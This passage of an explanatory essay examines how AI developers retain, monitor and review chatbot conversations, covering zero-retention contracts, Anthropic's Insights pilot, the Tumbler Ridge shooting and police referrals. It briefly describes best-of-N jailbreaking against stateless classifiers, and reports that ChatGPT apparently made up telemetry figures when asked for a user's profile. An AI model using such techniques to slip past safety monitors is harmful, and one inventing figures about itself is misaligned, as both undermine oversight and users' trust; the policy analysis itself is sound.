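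| Material | How long the developer keeps it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers sent through OpenAI's API | Normally up to 30 days |
| A Claude chat that the user deletes | Up to 30 days after deletion |
| Claude chats from users who allow training | Up to 5 years, in a de-identified form |
| A Claude chat that Anthropic's systems flag as a violation | Up to 2 years |
| The safety scores for that chat | Up to 7 years |

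Anthropic may therefore keep a classifier's score for five years after deleting the chat it scored. If the classifier was wrong, nobody could reread the chat to show it.

### Zero-retention contracts

Some businesses can't let a supplier keep their data. If OpenAI approves a zero-retention contract, it stores none of the customer's prompts or answers after processing a request. Its automated systems still check each request as it arrives and scan images for child sexual abuse, but OpenAI keeps any suspect image for its staff to examine.

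Checking requests one at a time misses some attacks. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends many slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will get past the safeguards. If each version has a 1 percent chance of succeeding, the attacker has a 95 percent chance of at least one success after 300 attempts. A classifier that keeps no record of earlier requests would treat those attempts as unrelated.

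Anthropic responded by ending zero retention for most users of its most capable models. Since 9 June 2026, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, it has required all prompts and responses for its Mythos-class models to be kept for 30 days. By default, its staff can't read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for example, an automated system flags it, and a log that they can't alter records each access. Anthropic has exempted some organisations, which can still use its Fable model with zero retention.

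OpenAI took a different approach in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which the customer keeps the conversations on storage it controls. OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across the conversations, but its staff learn only the type and severity of any misuse. The customer receives the full alert and can decide whether to share more.

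This resembles the customer-held record that might suit a classified network, and it has the same weakness when the customer is misusing the model. The full alert may show the customer how its misuse was detected, while OpenAI's staff have to decide without seeing the evidence whether to cut off the customer's access.

OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after giving written notice. If it does this to investigate or prevent a severe risk, its staff may read content that the classifiers flag. A customer's future content is therefore less protected than the content it has already sent.

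### Clio and the 2026 pilot

Classifiers detect kinds of misuse that somebody has already thought of. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for discovering patterns of use that nobody had anticipated. Willison explains in *Clio* that Claude summarises and groups people's conversations, in a process meant to remove private details before a person sees the results. The tool discards any group that is too small. Anthropic's staff might learn that many people want help with a tax form, but not who those people are.

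Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and, in a spring 2026 pilot, let outsiders choose the questions. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on the pilot, which involved METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. Each group wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for every conversation in a sample. The researchers received the categories and the share of conversations in each, but never the conversations themselves.

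| Group | Sample | Subject | Share of conversations in categories that Anthropic redacted or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people divide work with Claude | 4.28% |
| Oxford | About 250,000 Claude.ai conversations | How people feel while using Claude | 3.85% |
| METR | About 250,000 Claude Code conversations | How much time coding agents save | 2.96% |

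The Stanford group found that in over half the conversations, people were delegating work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such work themselves. A classifier built to catch misuse would not have revealed this, because the users were doing nothing wrong.

All the conversations dated from April and May 2026 and came from people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) adds that the samples included no Team, Enterprise or API customers, so the pilot can't show how most companies use Claude. METR's sample was narrower still, because it included only people who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data. Although Anthropic itself receives nearly every request, METR had to rely on data from volunteers, much as Go's engineers did.

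Anthropic reviewed every category before sharing it. It released most of the categories that described misuse and withheld those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. This is sensible, though it removes some of the evidence about how the safeguards fail. Anthropic could not veto a finding for being embarrassing, but it chose partners it already knew and made the final decision about what data they received.

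Errors were hard to catch because nobody could compare a category with the chats behind it. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of AI conversations, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude data. Anthropic also warns that if a question requires Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small, and that the instructions given to Claude slightly favour categories that describe harm. The tool can therefore exaggerate danger, whereas reports from volunteers tend to understate misuse.

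Anthropic checked the privacy protections by giving a group at Imperial College London the results and two weeks to identify users from them. The group identified nobody, but it linked one category to a popular open-source project. The test is useful evidence about the summaries, but it did not cover how Anthropic treats the individual users whose chats its classifiers flag.

### Differences from telemetry

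A television owner can block the server that receives viewing data and keep watching. A chatbot user has no separate channel to block, because the developer runs its classifiers on the same message the user meant to send. Claude Code's client added a hidden marker to requests, so a user who knew about the marker could have removed it. Users can't remove a safety score that the developer calculates on its own server, because the score never passes through their network.

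Traffic capture, which exposed Grok Build's uploads, is also much less useful here. It would show users their own messages and the model's replies, which they can already read on screen, but not what the developer did with them.

Requesting a copy of the data doesn't fill this gap. *OpenAI's Telemetry*, from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, describes an export from one ChatGPT account that contained the conversations but none of the measurements OpenAI makes from them. The writer had first asked the model for those measurements and received a detailed profile. Most of its figures differed from those the writer then calculated from the export, so the model had probably made up at least some of them.

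Individual users also can't turn the monitoring off and keep the service. They can refuse to let the company train on their chats, but the classifiers still run. They consent only by accepting the terms when they sign up. That consent is weak, although chatbot users at least know that the company receives their messages, while Vizio's customers didn't know that Vizio was collecting data on what they watched. The argument for refusing an opt-out is also better than it was for Windows, because the monitoring may protect somebody other than the user.

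For the developer, the main advantage of running a chatbot on its own servers is coverage. In the earlier invented example of opt-in telemetry, 900 of the 910 people who misused a system sent no reports. If the developer had served the model itself, it would have received all their requests. OpenAI sought the same advantage when it limited its military models to the cloud.

The developer still has no stored history to search for many zero-retention customers, and it can't see what anyone does outside the service. It may read a question about rifles without knowing whether the person owns one. It also tracks accounts, so someone it has banned may return under another name. Receiving a dangerous request is also of little use if neither the classifier nor the reviewer recognises it.

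### What carries over

Since users can't inspect or stop the monitoring, they depend on the developer's promises more than the owner of a PC does. They need to know what triggers a review and what may follow. The developer should limit how long it keeps the data it collects, and an outsider should be able to check that it follows its own rules.

Safety reviews also need a limited purpose, because they can acquire other uses, as Microsoft's diagnostic data did. Anthropic lets users opt out of training, but its privacy policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, makes an exception for chats flagged for safety review. Anthropic may use those chats to improve its models' detection of harmful content or for safety research. These uses are close to the original purpose, so the exception is defensible. But *How long do you store my data?* doesn't mention the exception when it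 tells users that opting out keeps their chats out of future training.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students at her former school, and finally herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

An automated system at OpenAI had detected her account, and staff then considered both closing it and telling the police, according to a letter of 26 February from Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president of global policy, to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). The letter said that staff closed the account but did not tell the police, because they found no "credible and imminent planning" that met OpenAI's threshold for a referral.

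According to The Standard, citing the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated the case, and some urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that Altman was among those who overruled the safety staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school have also sued, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026).

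OpenAI contacted the police only after the attack, as the police confirmed in MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI publicly confirmed the ban once the press had the story, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) shows. When the attacker's name became public, OpenAI found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning users had missed, and passed that account to the police.

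By then OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible, so that a user no longer had to discuss a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account under the new criteria if it were discovered today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the automated systems' thresholds. In April Altman apologised to the community for not alerting the police, according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*.

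If O'Leary is right about the new criteria, OpenAI set its threshold too high in June 2025 and didn't need more data from the user's computer. But a company can easily say after an attack that it would now report the attacker, and outsiders can't test that claim without reading the conversations.

Canadian authorities have had only partial access to OpenAI's records. In April Canada's AI safety institute obtained all of OpenAI's "protocols" and began to write a report, according to Solomon in Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026). But in September British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). The institute can assess OpenAI's rules, but it would need the chats to judge how the company applied them to the shooter's account.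 OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons for refusing, and the lawsuits may eventually produce the record. For now, OpenAI controls the most important evidence about its own conduct, as Tesla does with its crash data.

Retention also affects which mistakes can be corrected later. In March Solomon asked OpenAI to reconsider whether to refer each message it had flagged in the past year, as Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*. Engadget's *Canadian government says OpenAI will take further steps to strengthen safety protocols* (2026) could not establish whether the company had agreed. Such a review is possible only if the developer has kept the messages. Anthropic's two-year retention of flagged chats would allow it, but a strict 30-day limit would not.

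### Should developers tell the police more?

After meeting OpenAI, Solomon said that Canadians expect AI companies to escalate credible warning signs "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg Law's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). Police can often find out what a reviewer can't, such as whether the person has a gun or has threatened someone before.

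Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) describes a case in Florida in which a financial analyst told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month and that she didn't know about the threats. OpenAI informed the FBI, and local detectives compared the chats with text messages he had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but OpenAI was probably the only organisation that could have given this warning.

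The main argument against reporting more is that most people who write about violence will never commit any. In an invented example, a chatbot has 500 million users, and 1,000 of them are planning an attack. The developer's procedure catches 95 percent of the planners and wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 other users. It would refer about 50,000 innocent people along with 950 planners, so fewer than one referral in fifty would be correct. Careful reviewers can reduce the number of false alarms, but lowering the threshold for reporting increases it.

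Even a referral that leads to an arrest can leave doubt about what the user meant. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days. He denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, OpenAI should have sent the replies too, because they might show whether he was answering questions, playing a role or asking for help with a plan.

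Huxiu also raises the concern that users who fear being reported will censor themselves, including people who might have accepted help. American law lets a company disclose chats in an emergency but doesn't set a standard for deciding when to do it. Geist (2026) calls for more transparency rather than police reporting.

More openness would make the disagreement easier to settle. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to the authorities between July and September 2026, but Rijo points out that it gave no breakdown by country, no figures for arrests and no comparison with earlier quarters. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 government requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. The company may therefore contact the authorities more often than they request users' conversations.

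OpenAI publishes more about the requests it receives than about the referrals it makes. For the second half of 2025, it reported 75 content requests and said it disclosed data in response to 62. It could publish similar figures for referrals, including how many the police considered credible and how many led to no action. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including those figures.

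Anthropic also refers users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about her violent ideas. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) counts two referrals in six weeks and no published threshold for either. One concerned an alleged threat against Anthropic's own chief executive. The company could hardly ignore that, but a published threshold would help show that it treats threats against other people the same way.

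On the available evidence, developers should tell the police about somewhat more of the cases that trained reviewers already consider serious. Relatively few additional people would be reported, and the holder of the Tumbler Ridge account might have been one of them. Letting a classifier contact the police without human review would be much harder to justify, because its errors would affect far more people.

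### Does monitoring push people towards local models?

If stricter monitoring drove the people with the most to hide to open-weight models, developers could know less about the worst misuse. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin.

OpenAI wrote in August that retention requirements conflict with many organisations' security obligations or their commitments to the people they serve. It was promoting its own alternative, Private Safety Processing, and gave no figures, but it probably would not have built that alternative unless customers cared about retention. Concern about retention doesn't show that any customer has moved to a local model, because a customer that rejects one developer's terms may choose a model on another company's servers.

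After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker from ChatGPT, she got around the ban with a second account, according to Narcity. One person's behaviour proves little about other users, but it shows that even a dangerous user may stay on the service after a ban.

A developer can't tell from its own logs why someone stopped using its chatbot, because the logs look the same whether the person switched to a local model, switched to a competitor or lost interest. Anthropic could at least check whether storing data reduces use among businesses. In June, some of its zero-retention customers had to accept 30 days' storage to use its newest models, while others were exempt, so it could compare how much each group used Claude afterwards. To find out where customers went, it would have to ask them, and people who left to misuse a model in private are unlikely to answer.
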